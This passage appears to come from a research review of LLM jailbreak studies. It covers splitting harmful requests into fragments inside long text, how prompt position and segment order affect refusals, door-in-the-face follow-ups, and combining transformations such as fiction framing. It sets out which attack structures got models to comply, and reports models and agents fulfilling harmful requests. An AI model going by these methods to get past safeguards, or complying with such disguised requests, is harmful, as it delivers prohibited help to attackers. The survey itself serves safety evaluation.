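Every prompt ended with the same neutral instruction to put the information together. In one version, the prompt contained only the request or its fragments and this instruction. In the other two, the researchers placed the request or its fragments at random points in old books, for a total length of 16,000 or 64,000 tokens. With 100 requests, four conditions and three lengths, the benchmark has 1,200 examples.

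A language model compared each reply with the original request and rated it from 1 to 5. Only a 5, for complete fulfilment, counted as unsafe. The "safety ratio" is the share of replies rated below 5, so it is not a refusal rate. A reply can contain clearly prohibited material, get a 4 for not quite doing what the user wanted, and still count as safe. The true refusal rates can be no higher than these figures and are probably lower. These are the averages for 15 models:

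| Condition | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct retrieval | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Single-hop aggregation | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Chain reasoning | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Multi-hop deduction | 52% | 40% | 40% |

Splitting the request at all causes most of the drop in safety. With no added text, dividing it into two fragments lowers the safety ratio by 40 points, and the hardest version, with four fragments and a missing link, lowers it by only 8 more. Length also matters, but nearly all of its average effect appears by 16,000 tokens.

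The averages hide large differences between models. In the next table, the "split" columns average the three fragmented conditions. With no added text, every model had a safety ratio of 100% for whole requests.

| Model | Whole, 16,000 | Whole, 64,000 | Split, no added text | Split, 16,000 | Split, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 100% | 85% | 71% | 78% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 75% | 74% | 71% |
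| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 100% | 72% | 50% | 61% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-Thinking | 100% | 100% | 44% | 64% | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 99% | 100% | 75% | 53% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 81% | 60% | 52% |
| GPT-oss-20b | 100% | 99% | 89% | 67% | 48% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 100% | 99% | 58% | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-oss-120b | 99% | 98% | 91% | 58% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 97% | 33% | 27% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 96% | 92% | 36% | 22% | 26% |
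| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89% | 91% | 8% | 19% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 91% | 91% | 24% | 19% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 96% | 96% | 35% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72% | 55% | 27% | 5% | 6% |

GPT-oss-120b was the safest model with no added text but lost 51 points by 64,000 tokens. Qwen3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did better in the longer texts than with the fragments alone. The standard models GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o mini also did badly, so the problem isn't specific to reasoning models. OpenAI, for example, has released several models since GPT-5.2, so the table is a poor guide to current products.

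The overall gap between whole and split requests is well supported. Resampling the 100 requests gave a 95% interval for the gap of 40.4 to 48.4 points with no added text and about 49 to 56 points at the longer lengths. When Fu and colleagues ran all 520 AdvBench requests on three of the models, the average for split requests fell from 80.6% with no added text to 47.3% at 64,000 tokens, while the average for whole requests stayed above 97%. Two models showed the same pattern on HarmBench, and one showed it with fragments written by a different model. The verdicts of three automated judges also matched closely, though the judges could share the same mistakes.

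### Whether the inference fails or the refusal does

A model might answer a split request because it never worked out the goal. To check, the researchers split harmless requests from similar domains in the same way and measured how often a model recovered the goal. In the fragmented conditions GPT-oss-20b, GPT-oss-120b and Gemini 3 Flash did so 95% to 100% of the time at every length. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-20b recovered every harmless goal from four fragments but had a safety ratio of only 40% on the harmful ones. Difficulty in assembling the pieces therefore can't account for the gap. (It couldn't easily account for it anyway, since a model that fails to work out a harmful goal is less likely to fulfil it completely.)

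In the control, GPT-oss-20b correctly handled only 75% of harmless requests that appeared whole in 64,000 tokens of text, a lower share than when the requests were split. The model may therefore have overlooked some whole harmful requests too, and these would have counted as safe, making the gap between whole and split requests look larger than it is. The 75% may be partly noise, though, because the accuracies are all multiples of 5%, which suggests small samples.

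Between working out a goal and refusing it there is another step, which is judging the goal harmful. Fu and colleagues looked for this step in the written reasoning that GPT-oss-20b produces before it answers, using split requests at 16,000 tokens and three settings for the amount of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Safe | Complied without identifying the harm | Complied with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
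| Low | 7% | 72.7% | 20.3% |
| Medium | 60% | 21.7% | 17.7% |
| High | 76% | 13.0% | 10.0% |

At low reasoning effort, the model usually combined the facts and answered without any sign that it had classed the result as harmful. More reasoning removed most of these failures and about half of those in which the model gave a warning but still complied. In the roleplay results of Chowdhury and colleagues, by contrast, the difference between harmful and benign requests was still largely present in the model's internal states, and refusal failed afterwards. The comparison is loose because written reasoning is not a complete record of what a model computes, and Fu and colleagues did not measure internal states. They also note that their analysis is observational.

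GPT-oss-120b also did better with more reasoning effort. From low to high effort, its safety ratio on split requests rose from 72% to 92% with no added text, and from 12% to 63% with 64,000 tokens of added text. Extra safety training had a worse tradeoff. On a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, two published methods raised the average safety ratio on split requests from 34.2% to 82.3% and 55.0%, respectively, but they also raised refusals of harmless test prompts from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%.

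It may be misleading to call this a test of harmless parts, because the parts often weren't harmless. A second model checked all 300 sets of fragments and found no single fragment that contained the full request, but it found that 161 sets had at least one fragment with a safety-relevant cue. The tested models often complied even when a cue was present.

Second, the fragments can contain parts of the answer. The instructions for writing them allowed specific technical detail, whereas the control contains only a request. In the pancake example, the user of the control prompt asks for a recipe, while the user of the split version supplies the ingredients and method and asks the assistant to write them up. An assistant may be more willing to organise material that the user already has, and the user learns less from the result. A better control would keep the same fragments and add one sentence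 stating the goal. If the safety ratio then returned to nearly 100%, the missing statement of intent would explain the drop. Without that control, the 40-point drop combines the effect of splitting the request with the effect of supplying parts of the answer.

*SEAM* (2026) comes closer to the pure case. It tests agents that operate a computer through its screen, on tasks where the instruction and each screen are harmless on their own and the harm follows only from facts on several screens combined. Across 17 configurations of 11 models, the agents widely carried out such harms, although they refused when the harm was stated openly and completed harmless versions of the same tasks. The proprietary models that avoided the harm did so largely by acting less, so their better results are weak evidence that they recognised it. An attacker can also spread fragments across an agent's files and tools,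 where no single check may cover all of them. *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* reports higher success rates for such attacks than for earlier ones.

### What splitting costs the attacker

A jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model's answer is wrong. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how much accuracy the model's answers lost under two "reconstruction attacks", which scatter a request across a larger harmless context and have the model reassemble it. Both attacks also made the model disguise its answer to get past a filter that read only outputs. This weakness in output-only filters led Anthropic to develop exchange classifiers.

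The researchers applied the attacks to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions with four answer choices each. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing would get about 25%, so the first attack removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the second removed about half.

These figures reflect splitting and disguise together. Fu and colleagues' harmless controls suggest that reassembly alone can be easy, at least when the model may answer in plain language, so much of the loss may come from the disguise. A model that has to solve a hard problem while writing in an unnatural format can fail in more ways. But the comparison isn't direct, because recovering the goal of a few sentences is much easier than answering a GPQA question. Testing each attack without the disguise would show how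 much of the loss comes from splitting.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave this kind of loss its name. If B is the model's accuracy without any safeguard or attack, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers under the jailbreak, then

jailbreak tax = (B − J) / B.

For Claude Opus 4, the formula gives a tax of about 56% for the first attack and 34% for the second, though Cunningham and colleagues may have counted refusals as wrong answers.

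Nikolić and colleagues trained or instructed models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, whose answers can be checked, and then tried to jailbreak the models. The jailbreak tax, or the accuracy lost in jailbroken answers, varied enormously among their eight attacks. On school mathematics, one model lost up to 91% of its accuracy under PAIR, while filling the prompt with example dialogues reduced accuracy only slightly. How often an attack got an answer did not predict how good the answer was. None of the eight attacks split the request into fragments, so the study does not measure how splitting affects accuracy.

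### Whether more capable models change the balance

Greater capability could help the attacker, because the model can assemble the fragments more easily and still answer well, but it could also help the defender if the model gets better at recognising the request they form. The evidence that it helps the attacker is stronger, but most of it comes from other kinds of jailbreak.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, applied 28 jailbreaks to Claude models of increasing capability. They tried ten ways of asking each question and kept the best result for each jailbreak, as a determined attacker would. These are the results on GPQA Diamond:

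| Model | Normal accuracy | Average under 28 jailbreaks | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

The last two rows show the same model. Letting it think longer cut the loss by about two thirds, so the attacker's loss depends on the settings as well as the model. Across all five benchmarks, the average loss was 33.1% for Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking.

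Nikolić and colleagues found no such trend. Their three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 to 405 billion parameters, had similarly high jailbreak taxes for most attacks. The difference may come from the attacks. In their study, the largest losses came from methods in which another model rewrites the prompt, and if the rewriting damages the question, a better target model can't repair it. They told the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. The jailbreaks in Zhu and colleagues apply fixed rules, and 19 of the 28 use ciphers. Stronger models decoded ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and success at decoding was correlated with correct answers. Like a cipher, splitting a request preserves all the information for a model that can recover it. The loss from splitting should therefore probably also shrink as capability increases, but Zhu and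 colleagues give no separate average for attacks that split the request.

Jailbreaks still reduce even the strongest model's performance on some tasks. On a test about planning DNA cloning experiments, Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. In a preliminary trial with long research tasks, nine jailbreaks lowered the score of a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training by 40% on average. Jailbreaks that added more text tended to reduce performance more, which may matter for fragments hidden in long documents.

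Extra reasoning helped the two GPT-oss models recognise reassembled requests, but general capability does not predict which models recognise them. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash had the highest mathematics ratings of the 15 models on LMArena, a public leaderboard, and the lowest safety ratios on split requests at 64,000 tokens. Claude Haiku 4.5 did better at that length than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 did better than GPT-5.1, and both did much better than GPT-4.1, but OpenAI may have changed its safety training between these models as well as improving their capability. The differences between developers look at least as important as those between weaker and stronger models.

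More reasoning can therefore help both the defender and the attacker, and the net effect depends on the size of each benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an older assistant answers 60 of 100 fragmented pancake requests and gets half of the recipes right, which gives 30 working recipes. A newer one answers only 35 but gets 90% right, which gives 31 or 32. The attacker is no worse off, even though the newer assistant refuses far more often. Zhu and colleagues studied accuracy separately from whether a jailbreak gets past the safeguards, and Fu and colleagues studied compliance without checking whether the answers were correct. Estimating the net effect for real models would require measuring compliance and accuracy on the same fragmented requests.

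## The position and order of segments

Fu and colleagues placed their fragments at random points in the text, so their averages cannot show whether the position of a request matters. To find out, a tester has to keep the parts of a prompt the same and change only their order.

The order of segments can matter because only text placed before a request can change the model's internal states at the request, as in the roleplay experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues. If a request for a pancake recipe comes first, the model processes its words almost as if nothing else were there, but the request is then much further from the start of the reply. This explanation does not predict which order is safer.

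### A request in a long harmless text

In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) followed each of 80 harmful requests from HarmBench with a long, harmless text on the same topic. They used a classifier to judge whether each reply fulfilled the request, and compared the results with those of PAIR and "many-shot" jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of harmful questions and answers.

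| Model | Request alone | With long harmless text | PAIR | Many-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 22.0% | 45.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 34.6% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 29% | 15.3% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 58% | 54.5% | 41.3% | 12.5% |

The increase on Llama is large, at about 28 of the 80 requests. On Gemini it is about five requests, which could easily be noise. On Mistral, the long text did better than the other two attacks, but all three did worse than the plain request. PAIR also did worse than the plain request on Llama and Gemini, so it is a weak baseline.

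Mistral's refusals kept falling as the text grew longer, but its success rate also fell slightly. Shah and colleagues conclude that the long text weakened both the model's safety behaviour and its ability to do the task.

### Moving the request

In a separate experiment, Shah and colleagues fixed the length at 20,000 tokens and varied the request's position in the text. Both models in this test, Llama and Qwen, gave the most harmful answers when the request came first. On Llama, attack success and non-refusals fell steadily as the request moved towards the end.

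On Qwen, the attack succeeded least often when the request was between a quarter and halfway through the text, but Qwen also refused least often there. Shah and colleagues think the model often failed to detect the request in that position, and so neither refused nor fulfilled it. When the request was at the end, Qwen detected it and refused more often.

They saw the same effect in a web-browsing agent built on GPT-4o, which complied more often when the harmful goal was near the start of its prompt than when it came after the page contents and the record of earlier actions. This held across several published ways of wording the goal.

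They offer two hypotheses for the effect of position. The first is that a model gives more weight to nearby tokens as it writes, so a request just before the reply influences it more. The second is that safety training mostly contains requests followed immediately by a refusal, so a request followed by thousands of words of other text looks unlike anything in that training. The second hypothesis is the coverage argument of Wei and colleagues applied to position.

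Elsewhere in the paper they suggest that models give late instructions a lower priority, which counts against the first hypothesis. The Llama results also make it unlikely. If the model had neglected late requests, it would have discussed the surrounding text and the non-refusal rate would have stayed high, but the model refused more. The experiments cannot distinguish between the other two explanations because they did not examine the model's internal states or change its training.

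In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave Llama-3-8B numbered lists of unrelated sentences, about 1,500 tokens long and one quarter harmful, and asked it to pick out the toxic, offensive or hateful ones. The model did best when the harmful sentences were in the first third of the list and worst when they were in the last third. This is evidence against a third possible explanation, that the model fails to notice harm at the start of a long text.

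Detecting an insult when told to look for one is a different task from refusing a request. The instruction also came before the list, so the early sentences were closest to it, and that closeness may have helped more than their early position. But the result is consistent with the order in which the model processes text. A request at the very start produces nearly the same internal states as one sent alone, so if the model answers it anyway, the failure probably happens after the model has detected the harm.

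### Separating length, relevance and position

Shah and colleagues describe context length as a primary cause of the loss of safety, even when the text is entirely harmless. Their main experiment can't establish this on its own, because the request came first and every extra page also increased the distance between the request and the reply. To separate length from position, they would also have to lengthen the text with the request at the end and check whether the attack's success rate still rose.

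Their own test of relevance also weakens the claim. Length alone was not enough on Llama, where random web-page code had much less effect than prose on the topic of the request. They suggest that relevant text draws the model's attention away from the harmful request, while the model largely ignores irrelevant text. But web-page code differs from prose in format as well as topic, so prose about an unrelated subject would have been a better control. Fu and colleagues used text from old books, which is close to that control. Even 64,000 tokens of it barely lowered the average safety ratio for whole requests, though their models were newer and their definition of an unsafe answer was stricter.

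Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, reached a different conclusion about relevance, that length matters more than content. They always put the request last, after up to 128,000 tokens of other material, and varied that material. On Llama models, harmless questions and answers and meaningless placeholder text both worked at least as well as harmful questions and answers.

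There are several reasons to be careful with this conclusion. Success rose with length, then fell, then rose again near the longest inputs. Most of the experiments also began with an instruction that encouraged harmful answers. With an ordinary, safe instruction, the models mostly resisted until the text was very long. The filler may therefore have made the models more susceptible to the harmful instruction, which is a narrower finding than a general effect of length. Kim and colleagues also kept only 50 requests, all of which the models had refused when asked plainly. This fixed the starting success rate at zero, but repeating the plain requests might have produced some successes too.

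Ghorbanpour and Fraser isolated one effect of length more cleanly by keeping the number of harmful sentences fixed and adding harmless ones. The models then found a smaller share of the harmful sentences, and more of the sentences they picked were harmless. They still estimated the proportion of harmful sentences fairly well, but often could not identify which sentences were harmful. Diluting harmful material seems to make it harder to locate, but it is still unclear how much of the effect on refusal comes from this and whether the added text has to be relevant.

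### Long text or more attempts

An attacker who can afford to send a long prompt could use the same resources to send a short one many times. Shah and colleagues compared the two for a fixed budget of B tokens. They took the length of a plain request as 100 tokens, so with L tokens of added text the attacker gets

N = B / (100 + L)

attempts. They estimated each request's success rate p from 100 runs, used the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^N, to calculate its chance of succeeding at least once, and then averaged the chances.

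The order of these steps matters. Suppose a pancake assistant never answers one question but answers another 20% of the time, and a user tries each question ten times. The chance of getting at least one answer is 0% for the first question and 89% for the second, an average of about 45%. Averaging the two success rates first gives 10% per attempt, which leads to a misleading 65% chance over ten attempts.

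For every budget they examined, some added text gave a higher success rate than none, and the best amount of text grew with the budget. They therefore call the attack "compute-optimal", but the calculation favours long text in two ways. First, it leaves out the compute used to write the text, which they justify by noting that a small, cheap model can write it in advance. Second, 100 runs are too few to measure rare successes. A request that succeeds once in 200 attempts will fail in all 100 runs about 61% of the time, and the calculation then puts its chance of success at zero, however often the attacker tries. In fact, with a budget of 50,000 tokens, an attacker could send the plain request 500 times and would succeed at least once about 92% of the time.

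However, the formula ignores the tokens in the replies, which would add more to the total for many short attempts than for a few long ones. The comparison shows that long text can compete with simple repetition on these models, but not that it is always more efficient.

### Advice to put the request last

Shah and colleagues recommend that developers put the user's goal at the end of the prompt. A system that answers questions about documents, for example, would insert the documents first and then the user's question. This change takes almost no effort, and on Llama it would have moved requests from the least safe position to the safest.

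Putting the request last has practical limits, though. The software controls only the segments it assembles. If a user pastes a long message with a request in the first line, the software has to find the request before it can move it. In an agent, every action and tool result adds text after the goal, so the goal does not stay last unless the software repeats it or moves it down.

Several attacks work with the request already at the end. Many-shot jailbreaking puts it after the examples, and Kim and colleagues put it after the filler. Shah and colleagues mention a 2024 attack, called Cognitive Overload, that puts the request after a series of distracting tasks. They explain the difference by arguing that distracting tasks occupy the model, while relevant text exploits its sensitivity to position. That may be right, but a defender cannot control which mechanism an attacker uses.

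Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, tested both positions with agents that carry out multi-step tasks using simulated tools. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. With random-token padding, agents running on GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast completed more of the harmful tasks when the task came last, which is the opposite of the haystack result.

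The likely reason is that the agents had largely stopped working. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. An agent that loses track of its task fails at it, whether the task is harmless or harmful, and putting the task last helped the agents carry out both kinds. At 20,000 tokens, by contrast, Llama could still carry out the request, so the result depended more on whether it refused. The two studies also differ in their models, tasks and padding, so this is only a plausible way to reconcile them.

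In the same study, as the random padding after the task grew to 200,000 tokens, refusals rose from about 5% to about 40% on GPT-4.1-nano but fell from about 80% on Grok 4 Fast. The paper gives Grok 4 Fast's final rate as about 10% in one place and about half the original rate in another. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals. They also found that some agents refused only after they had begun using tools, and that this happened relatively more often with long padding. Position in the prompt can therefore affect when an agent refuses as well as whether it does, and a late refusal may come after some of the harm is done.

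Putting the request last often helps with ordinary work, and it made Llama and Qwen safer than putting the request first. Developers therefore have reason to do it, but they should test it on the model they are using and have no reason to treat it as a general defence.

### Earlier turns in a conversation

Order also matters between messages. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed 50 sampled conversations per setting to a depth of 101 and found that the share of safe replies declined as the conversations went on. The share fell to 15% for one model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B. In one analysis, the simulated user's messages generally became safer while the replies got worse. If only the latest message mattered, the replies should have recovered. Earlier requests and unsafe answers remain in the context and may influence later replies, but the paper does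 not claim that they are the only cause. The study also does not isolate order, because the later messages differed from the earlier ones.

Jordan (2026) ran a more controlled test in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*. In the "door in the face" technique from social psychology, someone asks for too much, gets refused, and then asks for what they wanted all along. In the original 1975 field experiment, 50% of people agreed to the smaller request after refusing a larger one, compared with 16.7% of those asked directly.

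Jordan wrote 60 questions that each ask for one negative opinion about a type of institution, such as which advertising agency is the most complacent. The larger version asks for a ranking of every such institution, presented as objectively correct, with an insult for anyone who disagrees. The smaller question was word for word the same in every condition, and a reply counted as compliance only if two judge models agreed. These are the compliance rates:

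| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusal of the larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.7% | 0.0% | 17.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5% | 0.3% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20.3% | 4.7% | 37.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
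| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.2% | 3.7% | 12.0% |

The first and last columns effectively compare two orders, because in a conversation the model answers the first message before it sees the second. A user who asks the smaller question first therefore gets the same answer to it as one who asks only that question. Asking the larger question first helped on four Claude models, hurt on Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made no clear difference on the remaining two.

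Opening with a harmless question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points when pooled, so the measured effect of opening with a refused request depends on the control. Gemini 3 Flash complied more often after the refused request than after the harmless question, but slightly less often than when asked directly. Jordan also tried opening with a large request on an unrelated topic. On every model, compliance was lower after the unrelated request than after the related one, by 0.7 to 22.8 points, so stepping down from a larger version of the same request has some effect of its own.

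These results do not amount to a working jailbreak. All 60 questions ask for opinions and belong to one narrow family, which Jordan selected because Opus 5 sometimes refused them. The technique did not significantly increase compliance in any of the six models tested on requests from public test collections that they sometimes refused. The largest increase was 4.0 points, for GPT-5 mini, and Opus 5 complied 13.3 points less often.

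Most of the refused requests in those collections asked for something usable, such as instructions or code. Jordan rewrote 265 of them as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and the models answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time. The rewriting changed the core request, so these answers are not failures of structural robustness. The test of the technique left out the clearly harmful requests and tried each remaining one only once per condition. The test is good evidence against a large, general effect, but it could have missed a small one and does not show how the models would treat the harmful requests.

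### Three segments in six orders

Since the worst order differs between models, a tester cannot assume in advance that a particular order is the worst. Order can also have a very large effect. *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (Polyakov and Kuznetsov, 2026) found that changing only the order of the examples moved the success rate on GPT-5.4 between 6% and 76%, with 50 attempts per condition.

The pancake prompt has three segments (the brunch background, the request and the note on layout), and three segments can stand in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders. Suppose a tester sends each order 100 times and gets these invented results:

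| Order of segments | Recipes in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| Layout, background, request | 1 |
| Background, layout, request | 2 |
| Background, request, layout | 3 |
| Layout, request, background | 4 |
| Request, layout, background | 8 |
| Request, background, layout | 42 |

The mean is 10%. A second assistant that gives 10 recipes in every order has the same mean, but a user who knows the first assistant's weak order can get a recipe from it about four times as often as from the second. A tester who tries one order at random will miss the weak one five times out of six.

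Reporting the worst order solves this problem, but the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. If the tester tried each order only 20 times on the second assistant, the worst order would show a success rate of about 19% on average, although the true rate is 10% in every order. The tester can correct for this by choosing the worst order from one set of attempts and measuring that order's success rate on a fresh set.

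A third option is to count a question as broken if any order yields a recipe. With one independent attempt per order, the first assistant would fail 52% of the time and the second 47%. These figures are close mostly because the user gets six tries in both cases, so a fair comparison must give the plain request six tries too. The number of orders grows quickly, to 24 for four segments and 720 for six, so testing every order is realistic only for short lists.

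*LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 1,543 cases, each with an instruction and a document collection averaging 5,424 words. The model answers each case twice, once with the instruction before the documents and once with it after them. A case counts as safe only if both replies are safe, because Lu and colleagues reason that a secure model should be safe wherever the instruction appears. Of the 16 models they tested, only the two Claude 3.5 models scored above 55%.

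They compared these scores with the safety rates for the instructions alone, which needed only one safe reply. Claude 3.5 Haiku fell from 89.9% to 77.7%, and Llama-3.1-8B from 74.2% to 13.4%. Some of this drop comes from requiring a safe reply in both orders. If Haiku had been as safe in each order as it was without the documents, but had failed on different cases in the two orders, it would have scored 79.8%. The scoring could therefore account for up to 10.1 points of its 12.2-point drop. The same calculation for Llama gives 48.4%, so at least 35 points of its drop must come from the documents or their position. The combined score doesn't show which order was less safe, so a developer deciding where to put the user's request would need the separate rates.

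## Combinations of several prompt transformations

The comparisons of order used the same prompt parts in different arrangements. An attacker can also apply several transformations to one request in turn, for instance by translating it and then putting the translation into a story. People often assume that combining weak attacks in this way produces a strong one.

*h4rm3l* (Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues, 2024) credits Wei and colleagues with showing that combining attacks can raise success rates. In the roleplay experiments of Chowdhury and colleagues, the scenario and suffix together raised harmful compliance by much more than the sum of their separate effects. But those two segments belonged to one frame, and the researchers added each without altering the other. Two transformations picked from a list may not fit together, and the second can undo the first.

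### Twelve transformations alone

In *Compositional Jailbreaking*, Bugnot, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested every pair from a set of twelve common transformations. They first measured each transformation alone on the 520 requests in AdvBench. A language model rewrote each request according to instructions for that transformation, and the researchers sent the result to deepseek-chat, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. An attempt counted as successful only if one automated check classified the answer as unsafe and another classified it as fulfilling the original request, so answers that neither refused nor fulfilled the request did not count.

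| Transformation | deepseek-chat | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictional story | 63.1% | 69.9% | 46.6% |
| False premises | 16.3% | 9.1% | 9.8% |
| Fallacious arguments | 14.4% | 12.2% | 13.9% |
| Claimed special privileges | 12.9% | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| Roleplay | 8.3% | 3.0% | 1.7% |
| Example exchanges | 7.7% | 19.2% | 2.8% |
| Unfinished text to complete | 6.7% | 15.5% | 1.7% |
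| Translation | 6.2% | 24.4% | 4.4% |
| Encryption | 4.0% | 17.6% | 0.4% |
| Paraphrase | 2.9% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to ignore earlier ones | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Altered characters | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| **Average** | **11.9%** | **14.8%** | **7.0%** |

Fiction did far better than everything else on all three models. Without it, the averages fall to 7.3%, 9.8% and 3.4%. Roleplay is also a frame, but it did badly, so these results don't show that frames in general are strong. They also don't isolate the effect of the fictional frame, because the model that wrote the stories could reword the request.

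The table has no row for plain requests. Bugnot and colleagues assume that the models reliably block them, which is plausible because the paraphrases rarely worked.

### Completeness and validity

For each pair, the rewriting model applied one transformation to the request and then another to the result. Twelve transformations give 12 × 11 = 132 ordered pairs, because translating a request and then turning it into a story is different from doing the reverse. "Order" here means the order in which the attacker applies the transformations, which may differ from the order of the segments in the finished prompt.

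The researchers required a successful pair to meet two conditions. The first, completeness, is that both transformations must still be recognisable in the final prompt. If a user misspells "pancake" and then has a language model turn the question into a café story, the model will probably correct the spelling. The final prompt would then contain only one of the two changes, so testing it would not measure their combined effect.

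Bugnot and colleagues used language models to check prompts for each transformation. On 266 hand-labelled prompts, these checks were right 91.67% of the time on average. Measuring completeness requires two correct checks. If their errors are independent, at least one check is wrong for about 16% of prompts.

The second condition is validity. Write S(A) for the success rate of transformation A alone and S(A, then B) for the success rate when B follows A. The pair is valid on a given model if

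S(A, then B) > max(S(A), S(B)).

The pair therefore has to do better than its stronger member. Suppose a misspelling gets a pancake recipe in 5 of 100 attempts, a café story gets one in 60, and the misspelled story gets one in 45. The pair succeeds 15 percentage points less often than the story alone, so the user would do better to spell the story correctly. Comparing the pair only with the misspelling would hide this, because adding the story to the misspelling raises success by 40 points.

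Validity is still a fairly weak test for a pair, because an attacker with two transformations can also send two separate prompts. On GPT-4 Turbo, false premises succeeded 9.8% of the time and fallacious arguments 13.9%, so a combination of the two would be valid at 14%. If the two attacks succeed independently, trying one after the other would work on about 22% of requests. The combination would have to exceed that rate to be more useful than the separate prompts to an attacker who can try twice.

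### Most pairs fail

Depending on the model, only about 7 to 18 of the 132 pairs (5% to 14%) met both conditions. No pair consistently improved the success rate on all three models. For instance, three pairs that ended with example exchanges met both conditions on deepseek-chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo, but not on GPT-4 Turbo.

Some pairs failed because one change destroyed the other. When the altered characters came first, most combinations left no prompt in which both changes survived. By contrast, a false premise and the change paired with it both survived in about 420 of 520 prompts on average.

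However, pairs that kept both changes were not necessarily effective. When an instruction to ignore earlier instructions was combined with altered characters, translation, encryption or paraphrase, both changes remained in an average of 338 prompts, but the average success rate was 0.76%. The instruction almost never worked alone, and adding a second change did not make it effective.

The pairs containing fiction show why the choice of baseline matters. Several weak transformations did much better when followed by fiction, but these pairs consistently did worse than fiction alone. Their strength came from fiction, and the other transformation weakened its effect. Comparing each pair only with its first member would wrongly suggest that the two transformations reinforce each other.

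One of the paper's tables seems to contradict this, because it marks false premises followed by fiction as a gain on all three models. The table and the text are consistent only if the gain is measured against a prompt that uses only false premises.

When fiction came first, the pairs generally did even worse than with fiction second, and worse than fiction alone. A likely reason is that the second rewrite determines the final text, so a transformation applied after the story can garble it, shorten it or bury it under other material.

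This may also explain the contrast with the roleplay results. Chowdhury and colleagues placed fixed segments side by side, so each reached the model intact, whereas Bugnot and colleagues passed the whole prompt through a second rewrite. Their result shows that rewriting a prompt twice is usually a poor way to combine attacks, but not that the components of a jailbreak rarely reinforce each other.

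### How much weight the percentages can bear

The range of 5% to 14% depends on a filter. To avoid success rates based on a handful of prompts, Bugnot and colleagues discarded every pair whose number of complete prompts fell below the median for that model (134 of 520 on deepseek-chat). A cut at the median removes about half the pairs whatever the data, which explains the paper's statement that roughly half the pairs failed to preserve both changes.

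The discarded pairs count as failures. Of the pairs the researchers tested for validity, 10% to 28% passed, about twice the share when discarded pairs are included. Some of the discarded pairs might have worked well on the few prompts where both changes survived.

The comparison has a more serious problem. The success rate of a pair covers only prompts in which both changes survived, while the rate for each single transformation covers all 520, so the two groups may contain different requests. For example, a café story might get recipes for 80% of short pancake questions and 40% of long ones, or 60% overall if the set is split evenly. If a second change survives only in the short questions and the pair succeeds on 70% of those, the pair appears to be 10 points better than the story alone, even though it is 10 points worse on the same short questions.

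The bias could also be in the opposite direction if the changes survive mainly in requests that models refuse more often. Measuring the single transformations on the same subset of requests would show its direction.

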